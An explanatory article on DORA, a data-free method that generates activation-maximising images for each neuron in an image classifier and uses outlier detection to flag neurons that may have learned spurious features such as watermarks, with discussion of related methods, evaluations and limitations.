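# DORA: finding neurons that learned spurious features without using data

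## What is DORA, and what problem was it built to solve?

DORA (Data-agnOstic Representation Analysis) is a method for inspecting a trained image-recognition network without using its training images. For every neuron in a chosen layer, DORA generates images that strongly activate that neuron. It then runs those images through the network, compares the neurons by how they respond to one another's images, and flags the outliers. The flagged neurons may have learned to detect something nobody intended, such as watermarks.

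Kirill Bykov, Mayukh Deb, Dennis Grinwald, Klaus-Robert Müller and Marina Höhne introduced the method in *DORA* (2022). Most of them worked at the Technical University of Berlin (TU Berlin), and their other affiliations include the ATB research institute in Potsdam, the Berlin AI institute BIFOLD, UiT The Arctic University of Norway, Korea University and Google Research. They posted a preprint (the first version) in June 2022 and presented a poster at a 2023 workshop on the pitfalls of limited data and computation at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. They published the peer-reviewed article (the final version) in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2023, and a July 2023 revision of the preprint matches it. The first version ran standard outlier detectors directly on the neurons' recorded responses, while the workshop poster and the final version use a new measure of the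 distance between two neurons.

Two unrelated AI projects have nearly the same name. NVIDIA's DoRA (2024) is a method for fine-tuning large models efficiently. *ChainDoRA* (2026) describes it as splitting each weight matrix into a magnitude and a direction, then learning the magnitude separately and adjusting the direction with a small update. Meta's DORA (2021) is an agent that plays the board game Diplomacy.

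### Neurons, and what they can learn by accident

The image classifiers DORA examines are made of layers, each with many neurons. A neuron takes in numbers from the layer below and outputs one number, its activation. Bykov and colleagues treat a neuron as the whole function from the input image to that number, so they can ask what sort of image raises it. In many networks, a unit scans the image and produces a small grid of numbers, say 7 by 7, which Bykov and colleagues average to get a single number. The final layer has one output neuron for each category. An output neuron's raw score is its logit, and the category with the highest logit is the network's answer. ResNet18, a small and widely used network, has 512 neurons in the layer just before the output and 1,000 output neurons, one for each category in ImageNet, the collection of more than a million labelled photographs on which people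 usually train such networks.

Nobody specifies what the 512 neurons should detect. Training adjusts the network until its answers match the labels, and the network can learn any pattern that helps. Some of these patterns are spurious features, which occur alongside the right answer in the training data but have nothing to do with the task. When a model gets its answers right by relying on one, researchers call it Clever Hans behaviour, after a Berlin horse that became famous in the early 1900s for seeming to do arithmetic. In 1907 it emerged that the horse was reading the examiner's body language, as *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2019) recounts.

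Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found a now-standard example in PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs. About a fifth of its horse pictures carry a source tag, a watermark-like label in a corner. One classifier, an older type of model that is not a neural network, recognised horses very accurately but relied mainly on the tag. Removing the tag from a horse picture considerably lowered the classifier's score for "horse", and pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse". A neural network trained on the same pictures relied on the horse and rider instead, and removing the tag barely affected its output.

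The stakes are higher with skin-cancer images. In *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021) used images from a public archive. A coloured patch appears in 46% of their images of benign lesions and in none of those of malignant lesions. (Anders and colleagues describe the patches as plasters; Nauta and colleagues call them colour calibration charts.) Nauta and colleagues trained a standard network on these images and then pasted patches next to malignant lesions. The share of malignant lesions that the network caught fell from 88.6% to 19.1%. The shortcut accounts for only part of this fall. A second network, trained on images with the patches painted over, also caught fewer, dropping from 83.9% to 51.2%, perhaps because it had never seen a coloured patch.

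The evidence from chest X-rays is less direct. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, pooled X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% were positive for pneumonia, and from the US National Institutes of Health, where 1.2% were. Because these rates are so different, the hospital alone predicts the diagnosis fairly well. When Zech and colleagues ranked the X-rays only by hospital, they got an AUC of 0.861. AUC is the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

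Zech and colleagues trained a network to tell the two hospitals apart, and it classified more than 99.9% of the X-rays from both places correctly, in part by detecting the metal token that technicians lay on the patient in the corner of the frame. Because that network was trained to identify hospitals, its result shows only that a shortcut was available to pneumonia detectors. Better evidence that detectors take such shortcuts comes from an experiment in which Zech and colleagues set the pneumonia rate for each hospital in the training data. When the rates were equal, a pneumonia detector reached an AUC of 0.739 on new X-rays from the same hospitals and 0.732 on X-rays from Indiana. When nearly all the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, the AUC rose to 0.899 on new X-rays from the same hospitals and fell to 0.641 on those from Indiana.

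A spurious feature can make a model look better in testing. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, point out that test images often share the spurious features of the training images, so accuracy stays high until the model is deployed elsewhere.

### Why heatmaps miss what nobody suspects

The usual way to see what a model relies on is to explain its individual predictions. Layer-wise relevance propagation, the technique Lapuschkin and colleagues used on the horse pictures, starts from the output score $f(\mathbf{x})$ for an image $\mathbf{x}$ and passes it backwards through the model, dividing it at each step among the inputs that contributed. Every pixel $p$ ends up with a share $R_p$, and the shares add up to the score:

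$$\sum_p R_p = f(\mathbf{x})$$

Colouring each pixel by its share of the model's output produces a heatmap. On a picture of a horse with a tag, the heatmap highlights the tag, so a viewer can easily see that the model relied on it.

A heatmap explains one prediction on one image, so a person can spot a spurious feature only by looking at heatmaps of images that contain it. Other images give normal-looking heatmaps even if the model relies on the feature elsewhere. If a fifth of the images in a category contain the feature, ten heatmaps picked at random will include at least one such image about 89% of the time, but if one image in a hundred contains it, the figure is about 10%. ImageNet has a thousand categories to check. Some features, such as a colour cast or a blurred background, also don't show up well as a bright spot because they cover much of the picture, including the parts where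 the object is.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations of a model's answers can reveal a spurious feature the user doesn't know about. They trained models on images, adding a hospital tag, a stripe pattern or a background blur to those in one category only. They counted a model as relying on the added feature if inserting it into images from other categories switched the answer to that category more than 85% of the time. Then they compared explanations from these models with explanations from normal models, using images without the feature, because a user unaware of it would have only such images. The comparison did not reliably show which models relied on the feature.

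They also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Participants judged whether a dog-breed classifier was fit for deployment. Each person saw its predictions, either alone or with heatmaps, scores for how much named concepts mattered, or the most influential training images. None of the explanations helped participants spot the problem if they hadn't been warned about spurious features. Among those who had been warned, only the concept scores helped, and only for visible features. However, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way of grading explanation methods and argues that some may detect unknown spurious features. Bykov and colleagues side with Adebayo and colleagues, and cite their result as a reason to look for another approach.

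### SpRAy: sorting the heatmaps by machine

One response is to keep the heatmaps and automate the search through them. Lapuschkin and colleagues did this with Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), and Müller is an author of both SpRAy and DORA. SpRAy computes a heatmap for every image of a category and scores how similar each pair of heatmaps is. A common choice of score for heatmaps $h_i$ and $h_j$ is

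$$s_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\|h_i - h_j\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

which is 1 for identical heatmaps and falls towards 0 as they diverge, at a rate that $\sigma$ controls. The scores define a network of links between heatmaps. Spectral clustering, a standard technique for finding tightly linked groups in such a network, then sorts the heatmaps into clusters, and a person looks at each cluster to work out what strategy it represents.

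On the PASCAL horse pictures, SpRAy produced four clusters. In one, the classifier relied on a horse and rider, and in another on hurdles and other surroundings of the sport. In the remaining two it relied on the source tag, with one cluster for upright pictures and one for wide ones. SpRAy also found a problem in the neural network that had seemed fine on horses. The researchers had padded the borders of pictures to make them square, and the network was recognising some aeroplanes by the plain blue padding. Lapuschkin and colleagues had missed this earlier when they went through heatmaps for all 20 PASCAL categories by hand.

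SpRAy still requires a lot of human work. Anders and colleagues, who extended it to ImageNet, added a score for how cleanly a category's heatmaps separate into clusters, so that an inspector could start with the most suspicious categories. This helped them find watermarks on pictures of garbage trucks and cartons, among other things. But the most distinct clusters are not always the spurious ones. For "swimming trunks", the top two clusters held good pictures of swimming trunks, and the spurious feature, bare male torsos, came third out of 32. A low score did not rule out a spurious feature either.

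Bykov and colleagues add that the original SpRAy compares heatmaps pixel by pixel, so a watermark whose position varies between images may not form a cluster. Anders and colleagues had partly solved this by computing the heatmaps at deeper layers, where position matters less. SpRAy remains in use, and Delzer and Bender know of no other broadly suitable way to sort images by the spurious features they contain, except labelling them by hand. They also find that it works poorly when the features are complex or when very few images lack the shortcut.

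All of these refinements still need a dataset. SpRAy can only find a spurious feature if the images it processes contain that feature, and the people who want to check a network often don't have its training images. Many developers keep their training data private, and some collections are too large to go through.

### Asking the neurons instead

DORA examines a network's neurons instead of its predictions. A layer has a fixed and fairly small number of neurons, however many images the network was trained on. If the network relies on watermarks, something inside it presumably has to detect them. To find out what a neuron detects, researchers look for images that activate it strongly. This approach has roots in neuroscience, where researchers look for the stimuli that most excite an area of the brain.

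There are two ways to get such images. One is to run a dataset through the network and keep the real images that activate the neuron most. Bykov and colleagues call these natural activation-maximisation signals (n-AMS), or natural signals for short. The other is to start from random noise and use an optimisation procedure to raise the neuron's activation as high as it can. This produces a synthetic signal (s-AMS) and requires only the network. Synthetic signals look like dense, dreamlike patterns, and Bykov and colleagues accept that people generally find natural ones easier to understand.

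Natural signals have their own weakness, which is that the dataset they come from may not contain the feature a neuron detects. Bykov and colleagues illustrate this with a neuron in CLIP ResNet50. CLIP is a family of OpenAI models that learned to match pictures with text, from a very large training set that OpenAI has not released. Anyone who wants natural signals for a CLIP neuron therefore has to borrow another dataset, and ImageNet is the obvious choice. Unit 744 in the last convolutional layer responds to *Star Wars*, but ImageNet has no *Star Wars* pictures. The ImageNet photographs that activate the unit most would therefore give a mistaken idea of what it detects, while the synthetic signal shows recognisable *Star Wars* imagery. This one hand-picked neuron doesn't show how often borrowed photographs mislead. But the same thing could happen with any feature that is in the training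 data and missing from the borrowed dataset, and an unsuspected spurious feature is a likely candidate.

With synthetic signals alone, a person would have to look through a great many strange images, because the layer that contains unit 744 has 2,048 neurons. DORA narrows the search by using an outlier detector to flag neurons that respond differently from most of their layer. The hypothesis is that a neuron that detects watermarks should be among them, because watermarks have little in common with the animals and objects that a network learns to name. Some neurons will be unusual because they detect something rare but relevant to the task. DORA can't distinguish these from the spurious ones, so a person still has to examine each neuron it flags.

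## How does DORA compare neurons without any data?

DORA works on one layer at a time, which the user chooses. Bykov and colleagues mostly choose the last layer before the output. Neurons there respond to complex patterns, such as objects and lettering, and people who adapt a ready-made network to a new task often reuse that layer unchanged. To find the unusual neurons in a layer, DORA measures how different any two neurons are, based on how they respond to each other's generated images.

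### Generating the images

For each neuron $f_i$, DORA looks for the image that makes the neuron's output as large as possible:

$$\tilde{s}^{\,i} = \underset{\tilde{s} \in \Theta}{\arg\max}\; f_i(\tilde{s})$$

Here $\Theta$ is the set of images the procedure can produce. The output has many local peaks, so DORA settles for climbing one of them by gradient ascent. It starts from random noise. At each step it calculates how a small change in each of the numbers that describe the image would affect the neuron's output, and then nudges all of the numbers in the direction that raises it. If $z$ stands for those numbers and $x(z)$ for the image they describe, one step in its simplest form is

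$$z \leftarrow z + \eta\, \nabla_z f_i\big(T(x(z))\big),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $T$ is a small random change to the image. DORA repeats this $m$ times.

The technique comes from *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017). Adjusting the pixels directly tends to produce fine-grained noise that activates the neuron strongly but looks like nothing in a photograph. Olah and colleagues don't fully understand why, but they think part of the cause is that networks shrink the image as it passes through the layers, which creates checkerboard patterns in the gradient. They also see a close link between this noise and adversarial examples, which are images altered to fool a network.

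DORA uses two of Olah and colleagues' remedies. It describes the image as a sum of waves, from coarse to fine, instead of as a grid of pixels. Scaling the waves to carry equal energy makes it easier for the optimisation to build up broad shapes. DORA also shifts, rotates and rescales the image slightly at random before each step. A noise pattern that depends on exact pixel positions stops exciting the neuron after a small shift, while a stripe or a letter still excites it. Olah and colleagues also correct for the way colours vary together, using correlations measured in the training set. Copying that step requires a small summary of the data, but none of the images.

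Different starting noise can lead to different peaks, so DORA generates $n$ images for each neuron. For the 512 neurons in ResNet18's second-to-last layer, Bykov and colleagues used 5 images per neuron and 500 steps per image, or 512 × 5 × 500 = 1.28 million optimisation steps. Generating the images takes by far the most computation of any part of the method, because the next stage only runs the 2,560 finished images through the network once. For DenseNet121, where the layer they examined has 1,024 neurons, they cut the number of steps per image to 150 to save time.

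### From responses to a distance

DORA feeds every image back into the network and records the output of every neuron in the layer. It then averages over the $n$ images that belong to each neuron. The average response of neuron $j$ to neuron $i$'s images is

$$\mu^i_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} f_j(\tilde{s}^{\,i}_t).$$

For ResNet18, these averages fill a table with 512 rows and 512 columns. Row $i$ holds the whole layer's responses to neuron $i$'s images, and this row is the neuron's layer-wise activation vector, $r_{i*}$. The pair-wise form uses only four entries of the table, namely the responses of neurons $i$ and $j$ to their own and each other's images:

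$$r_{ij} = \begin{pmatrix} \mu^i_i \\ \mu^i_j \end{pmatrix}, \qquad r_{ji} = \begin{pmatrix} \mu^j_i \\ \mu^j_j \end{pmatrix}$$

The Extreme-Activation (EA) distance depends only on the angle $\theta$ between two such vectors:

$$d = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{1 - \cos\theta}$$

The pair-wise distance uses the angle between $r_{ij}$ and $r_{ji}$, and the layer-wise distance uses the angle between $r_{i*}$ and $r_{j*}$. If that angle is $\theta$, the distance is $\sin(\theta/2)$, which is 0 for vectors that point the same way, about 0.71 for vectors at right angles and 1 for opposite vectors. Outputs in ResNet18's second-to-last layer can't be negative, so the vectors there are never more than 90 degrees apart and the distance is at most about 0.71.

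The distance depends only on the angle between vectors, so a neuron doesn't end up far from the others just because its images activate the whole layer strongly. The first version of DORA didn't use this distance, so a vector could stand out simply by being long.

Some invented numbers show how the distance behaves. Suppose neuron A's images produce an average output of 10 from A and 8 from B, while B's images produce 7 from A and 9 from B. The vectors are (10, 8) and (7, 9), so

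$$\cos\theta = \frac{10 \times 7 + 8 \times 9}{\sqrt{164}\,\sqrt{130}} \approx 0.97$$

and the distance is about 0.12. Each neuron responds strongly to the other's images, so DORA treats them as similar. If instead each neuron barely responds to the other's images, with vectors (10, 0.5) and (1, 9), the distance is about 0.65.

The pair-wise and layer-wise distances between two neurons can differ. For example, two neurons might not respond to each other's images at all, while both sets of images excite the same two other neurons in the layer. If the layer-wise vectors are (10, 0, 8, 8) and (0, 10, 8, 8), the pair-wise distance is 0.71 and the layer-wise distance is only 0.47. Bykov and colleagues used the layer-wise distance to look for outliers in ResNet18.

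### The same comparison with real photographs

Researchers who have a suitable dataset can use natural signals instead. They take $n$ blocks of $d$ images and keep the image from each block that activates the neuron most. Larger blocks give more extreme images, much as more optimisation steps do for synthetic signals. Bykov and colleagues compared some of ResNet18's output neurons using all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set, split into 100 blocks of 500. The vectors for two similar dog breeds, "Siberian husky" and "Alaskan malamute", were almost parallel, while those for "Siberian husky" and "aircraft carrier" were at right angles. They chose these categories by hand to illustrate the distance, so the result is only a weak test of it.

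An advantage of the EA distance is that a person can inspect the few images behind it. Bykov and colleagues used ten images per neuron, each the one that activated it most strongly out of 10,000. They found that ResNet18's output neurons for "Zebra" and "Lionfish" respond strongly to each other's images. Both animals have black and white stripes in these images, which would explain the result. Correlating two neurons' outputs over a whole dataset would not identify a small set of images to inspect.

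Even when the dataset contains the right feature, photographs also show whatever usually accompanies it, so it can be hard to tell which of these things the neuron responds to. Olah and colleagues argue that optimisation helps separate the causes of a neuron's activation from things that merely occur alongside them.

The data-aware version of the distance standardises each neuron's outputs by subtracting the neuron's average over a dataset of photographs and dividing by its standard deviation. DORA can't calculate these values without a dataset, so it uses raw outputs.

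This can change the distance a lot. The dissimilar pair above has vectors (10, 0.5) and (1, 9). Adding 10 to every output of the second neuron changes the vectors to (10, 10.5) and (1, 19), and the distance falls from about 0.65 to about 0.35, even though the neuron still detects the same things and ranks all images in the same order. Multiplying the second neuron's original outputs by ten instead would give a distance of about 0.52. Standardising would undo both changes.

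Bykov and colleagues acknowledge that adding a constant affects the synthetic distance, but report that the angles between synthetic activation vectors were usually close to those between natural ones in their experiments. That is reassuring for the networks they tested, but it might not hold for a network whose neurons have very different baselines.

### The map and the outlier detector

A layer of 512 neurons has 130,816 pairs, which is too many distances to read. Bykov and colleagues therefore draw a map of the layer, which they call a representation atlas. They make it with UMAP, a standard algorithm that arranges points in two dimensions, keeping close neighbours together as far as possible. On their map of ResNet18's 1,000 output neurons, they coloured each point by its broad category in WordNet, a database that organises English words by meaning. Neurons from related categories formed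 visible clusters. A flat map can't preserve all the distances among hundreds of neurons, so it is mainly useful for spotting groups to look at more closely, and the outlier detector uses the original distances instead.

The detector is usually Local Outlier Factor (LOF), a general-purpose method from 2000 that compares how crowded a point's surroundings are with how crowded its neighbours' surroundings are. For a neuron $p$, let $N(p)$ be its $k$ nearest neighbours, and let the density $\rho(p)$ be 1 divided by the average distance from $p$ to those neighbours. Leaving out a correction that steadies the score when points are very close together, the formula is

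$$\mathrm{LOF}(p) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{o \in N(p)} \frac{\rho(o)}{\rho(p)}.$$

A score near 1 means the neuron's surroundings are about as crowded as its neighbours'. If a neuron's average distance to its neighbours is 0.4, and their average distance to theirs is 0.1, its score is 4. Comparing densities locally stops LOF from flagging every neuron in a part of the layer that is sparse throughout. It can also let a tight group of spurious neurons look normal if the group has more members than $k$, which Bykov and colleagues set to 20 for ResNet18.

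LOF gives each neuron a score. The contamination setting determines how high a score must be to count as an outlier, by fixing in advance the share of neurons to flag. At 1%, LOF flags about five of ResNet18's 512 neurons, whether none of them learned spurious features or fifty did. When Bykov and colleagues raised the setting for DenseNet121 from 1% to 3.5%, the number of flagged neurons rose from 10 to about 35. The setting doesn't change the ranking, so in practice the choice depends on how many neurons someone is willing to examine. Flagged neurons are among the most isolated in their layer, but someone still has to judge whether they are isolated enough to worry about.

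### Do the strongest activations show what a neuron detects?

DORA assumes that the inputs that raise a neuron's output most show what the neuron has learned. Bykov and colleagues concede that this may oversimplify, because it ignores features that raise the output only moderately or lower it. But they say their distance measure works well in their experiments and especially suits neurons whose outputs can't be negative.

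A spurious feature could easily be one that activates a neuron only moderately. O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024), in *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, showed this with images of white squares, ovals and hearts on a black background. In about 60% of their training images, the position matched the shape, with squares on the left, ovals in the middle and hearts on the right. They trained a small network to name the shape, then ranked test images by the output of its "square" neuron. The top six were all large squares of similar size, and nothing about them suggested that position mattered. They then took six random images from around the point where the neuron's output crosses zero. Three of these weren't squares, but they were on the left, where squares usually appeared in training.

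This is a toy example with very few images. The position shortcut wasn't harmful at this strength, since it helped the network on test images where shape and position were unrelated. But O'Mahony and colleagues report the same pattern at strengths that did reduce accuracy. DORA would probably miss a neuron like this one. The images DORA generates for it would mostly show squares, so its activation vector would look much like that of any other square detector. DORA has a better chance of finding a neuron that responds mainly to the watermark or some other spurious feature.

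Research on language models gives the assumption some support. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that uses only some of its parts for each piece of text. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in those parts raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. They also found that neurons have most of their influence on the rest of the model when their outputs are in roughly the top or bottom 3% of their range. DORA generates images only for the top end, which is enough for neurons whose outputs can't go below zero but could miss something in other neurons.

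Other language models depend more on weak activations. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) ran a similar test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in error. The smallest Gemma 3 model had to keep 37.9% of its neurons active on each piece of text and the largest 21.5%, compared with 7.8% for the Qwen model. These figures can't safely be applied to image networks, but they suggest that the strongest activations leave out much more in some models than in others.

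### What if a neuron detects several things?

DORA averages a neuron's responses into a single vector, which works best if all of the neuron's generated images show the same thing. But Olah and colleagues give an example of a neuron that responds to cats, foxes and cars. Suppose three of its five images showed cats and two showed cars. Its vector would fall between those of cat neurons and car neurons, and LOF might flag it only because it resembled neither. Missing a neuron that had learned a spurious feature would be worse for DORA's purpose. If a neuron detected both cats and watermarks, and four of its five images showed cats, its vector would stay close to those of ordinary cat neurons and LOF would probably not flag it.

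DORA relies on different random starts to vary its five images, but all five might still show the same kind of thing, such as cats. Olah and colleagues warn that optimisation can reveal only part of what a neuron detects. One of their images suggested that a neuron detected the tops of dogs' heads. When they generated several images together and rewarded differences between them, they found that the neuron responded mostly to the texture of fur. Even a photograph of a spoon with a similar colour and texture activated it.

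Bykov and colleagues accept that neurons with several meanings are a problem for their distance measure, as they are for every other distance between neurons. They note that the responses of such a neuron can vary widely before averaging, so a user could check for this. They leave a proper solution to future research and argue that simple averaging works well enough for now.

How serious the problem is depends on how common these neurons are, and research from late 2026 suggests that they are rarer in language models than many researchers had thought. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimates in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that roughly 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. These estimates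 come from preliminary audits, and Cammarata cautions that the figures depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation one includes. Tigges and colleagues, who include Cammarata, similarly find that most neurons in their model have one dominant role, though some have several.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, report that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This gives DORA only limited support, because they looked at what neurons add to a language model's output, whereas DORA compares what activates them. One of their neurons adds the name "John" both when the text is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is about who wrote the fourth Gospel, though these inputs have little else in common. An image neuron like that could lead DORA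 to average two unrelated kinds of picture.

Bykov and colleagues tested DORA only on image models, where Cammarata's evidence is mixed. Cammarata and other researchers originally found almost no easily interpretable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image network. Cammarata reports that after changes to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. Averaging should therefore be much less of a problem for DORA in some image networks than in others, even when they were trained on the same images.

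## Does the distance reflect meaning, and does it find neurons that do not belong?

Nobody knows in advance what the neurons in a network's second-to-last layer detect, so it is hard to check whether DORA's distances between them are right. Output neurons are easier to check because each has a category name. Bykov and colleagues compared the distances between output neurons with how close their names are in meaning. They also mixed some neurons that clearly did not belong in with another network's output neurons, and tested whether outlier detectors could find them. The first version of the paper had a different test, in which they trained ten hidden neurons to respond to yellow stripes.

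### Agreement with human categories

The comparison with names covered eight networks trained on ImageNet and eight trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories. The ImageNet networks ranged from AlexNet, from 2012, to the more recent ViT and BEiT, which are built quite differently. The 1,000 output neurons of an ImageNet network form 499,500 pairs, and the 100 of a CIFAR-100 network form 4,950.

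For each pair, Bykov and colleagues compared the distance between the neurons with four measures of the distance between their names. Three of these use WordNet's hierarchy of categories. One, for example, builds on the Wu–Palmer similarity, which for categories $a$ and $b$ is

$$\frac{2\,\mathrm{depth}(c)}{\mathrm{depth}(a) + \mathrm{depth}(b)},$$

where $c$ is the most specific category that contains both. Two breeds of dog score high because "dog" is already deep in the hierarchy, while a dog and an aircraft carrier share only a very general category and score low. The fourth measure uses Word2Vec, which represents each word as a vector based on the words that tend to appear near it in text. Where a name had several words, they took the largest distance between any word in one name and any word in the other.

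They then used the Mantel test, which compares two tables of distances. If $d_{ij}$ is the distance between two neurons and $w_{ij}$ the distance between their names, the test statistic is the ordinary correlation over all pairs:

$$r = \mathrm{corr}(d_{ij}, w_{ij}), \quad i < j$$

The usual significance formula doesn't work here because each ImageNet neuron appears in 999 pairs, so the pairs are not independent. The Mantel test instead shuffles the names among the neurons many times and counts how often the shuffled correlation is at least as high as the real one. With this many pairs, even a weak correlation can be statistically significant, so the size of $r$ is more informative than its significance.

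The layer-wise distance from natural signals had an average correlation of 0.50 on ImageNet and 0.56 on CIFAR-100. With synthetic signals, the average was 0.40 on both datasets. For comparison, Bykov and colleagues used a standard measure that needs data, the Pearson correlation between two neurons' outputs over a dataset. The corresponding averages for this measure were 0.43 on ImageNet and 0.46 on CIFAR-100.

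The DORA paper describes the synthetic version as "on par" with measures that use data. That is roughly fair for Pearson correlation, which it trails slightly on both datasets, but it is well behind the natural version of the same distance. A correlation of 0.40 corresponds to about 16% of the variation in the name distances, against 25% for 0.50 and 31% for 0.56. The averages also include some weak cases, such as ShuffleNetV2 on ImageNet, where the correlation was only 0.16, or less than 3% of the variation. Good results on most networks therefore don't guarantee a good result on another.

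The ResNet18 result is probably a little too favourable, and the other networks are a fairer test, because Bykov and colleagues used ResNet18 to choose the number of images generated per neuron and the number of optimisation steps. They tried different settings and compared the resulting distances with the same name-based measures.

However, a low correlation doesn't necessarily mean that the distance is wrong. WordNet groups things by what they are rather than by how they look, which is all a network can use. For example, WordNet puts "Zebra" and "Lionfish" far apart, although their output neurons respond to each other's striped images. Even a distance that perfectly captured what neurons detect would disagree with WordNet about such pairs.

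The first version includes a comparison that avoids this problem. For each of ResNet18's 1,000 output neurons, Bykov and colleagues collected the 100 photographs that activated it most and added 100 random ones. They then measured how well every other output neuron's activations separated the two sets. If the "malamute" neuron's activations separate the husky neuron's top photographs from random ones, the two neurons detect similar things, regardless of WordNet's hierarchy. They report that these scores were strongly related to the cosine distances between synthetic signals. Cosine distance ranks pairs of vectors in the same order as the EA distance. This comparison seems more relevant to DORA than agreement with WordNet, though it covers only one network.

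### Finding planted outliers

A distance can agree with WordNet on average and still fail to make unusual neurons stand out. To test for this, Bykov and colleagues trained a ResNet18 on 200 categories of small photographs from Tiny ImageNet and the ten handwritten digits from MNIST. They treated the ten output neurons for digits as the outliers, then scored all 210 output neurons with five standard outlier detectors, using different distances.

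| Distance | Needs a dataset? | Mean AUC over the five detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Pair-wise EA, synthetic signals | No | 0.89 |
| Pearson correlation | Yes | 0.80 |
| Layer-wise EA, synthetic signals | No | 0.76 |

The pair-wise distance did better than Pearson correlation without using any data, while the layer-wise distance did slightly worse. An AUC of 0.89 means that, on average, about 22 of the 200 photograph neurons look more unusual than a given digit neuron. At 0.76, about 48 do. Someone who examined only the top few neurons might therefore miss most of the digit neurons, but AUC alone isn't enough to tell because it doesn't show which neurons rank highest.

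The choice of detector matters about as much as the choice of distance. With the layer-wise distance, LOF reached 0.87, so the other four detectors must have averaged only about 0.73. Bykov and colleagues used LOF with the layer-wise distance to study a real ResNet18, so 0.87 is the most relevant figure for that study. But they could compare detectors here only because they knew which neurons were the outliers. Someone inspecting an unfamiliar network doesn't know this and could easily pick a detector that works badly.

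The test is also easier than the real task because MNIST digits, which are pale strokes on a plain dark background, look nothing like photographs, and the network had a separate label for each digit. A watermark usually appears on top of an ordinary picture and has no label of its own. A neuron that responds to watermarks may therefore also respond to the cartons or trucks underneath them, which would place it closer to ordinary neurons.

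The first version's test planted the outliers in a hidden layer, where DORA is meant to be used. Bykov and colleagues took a ResNet18 already trained on ImageNet and trained it further on photographs of ten kinds of animal, with 1,446 photographs of each. They added three yellow stripes to 15% of the cat pictures. They also picked ten of the 512 neurons in the second-to-last layer and made them learn the stripes, using the training loss

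$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{CE}\big(f(X), y\big) + \frac{\alpha_1}{10}\sum_{i \in \mathcal{I}} \mathrm{CE}\big(h_i(X), T\big) + \alpha_2 \big\| h_{\text{others}}(X_{\text{striped}}) \big\|_2.$$

CE is cross-entropy, a standard penalty for wrong answers. The first term trains the network to name the animal. The second trains each of the ten chosen neurons, $\mathcal{I}$, to indicate whether a picture has stripes, as recorded by the label $T$. The third penalises any response to striped pictures from the other 502 neurons.

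Bykov and colleagues then tested how well ten outlier detectors could find the chosen neurons, averaging the results over ten trials. The best detector, which uses principal component analysis to look for vectors that don't fit the layer's main patterns of variation, had an AUC of 0.97. LOF and three others scored 0.93 or 0.94, and another four scored between 0.67 and 0.83. Isolation Forest, a popular detector that looks for points that a few random splits can separate from the rest, scored 0.51, about the same as guessing.

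The high scores are less impressive because the second and third terms of the loss train the chosen neurons to respond differently from the others. An image with stripes should excite the ten chosen neurons and few of the others, so their activation vectors should look very different from those of the rest of the layer. Ordinary training has no such terms, so many neurons in a real network might respond a little to a watermark while mostly detecting something else. The test also predates the EA distance and does not appear in the final version. The MNIST test is better evidence for the current method.

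In the stripe test, each of the ten trained neurons could distinguish striped from unstriped copies of ImageNet photographs with an AUC of at least 0.99, but the images generated for three of them showed no visible stripes. Bykov and colleagues suggest that the optimisation may have failed to converge, and note that these three neurons were further from the main group on the map. So a neuron can detect a spurious feature almost perfectly while its synthetic signal doesn't show that feature. This version of DORA generated only one image per neuron, and the five images in the final version should make such failures less damaging.

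### Can synthetic signals be trusted?

DORA can use unrealistic generated images as long as the network's responses to them preserve which neurons are similar. To check this, Bykov and colleagues produced natural and synthetic signals for ResNet18's 1,000 output neurons, fed both sets through the network and compared the angles between the resulting vectors. In the last few layers, pairs that were close with natural signals tended to be close with synthetic ones too. Together with the similar angles reported in the paper's final version, this is good evidence that the responses preserve similarity in the layers where people would normally use DORA, but most of the evidence comes from networks and settings that DORA's developers chose.

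Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, are more sceptical about feature visualization, the technique that DORA uses to generate its images. They reason that if a generated image of a cat explains how a network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same neurons along the way as photographs of cats do. They tested this on an unmodified InceptionV1, using ten generated images for each of ten randomly chosen categories. At every layer, they measured how similar the activations were for three kinds of pair: two photographs from the same category, two from different categories, and a photograph with a generated image for its category. They then put the last of these on a scale set by the other two:

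$$\text{score} = \frac{s_{\text{generated}} - s_{\text{different}}}{s_{\text{same}} - s_{\text{different}}}$$

A score of 1 means that the network processes the generated image as it would another photograph from the category, and 0 means that it processes the two no more similarly than photographs of a cat and an aeroplane. The score was close to 0 for the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third.

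Generated images don't do badly merely because they come from an unfamiliar dataset. Geirhos and colleagues repeated the comparison with photographs from two other collections, one of which contains no ImageNet categories. The network still processed photographs of the same thing in those collections far more similarly than it processed generated images and photographs, except in the last few layers.

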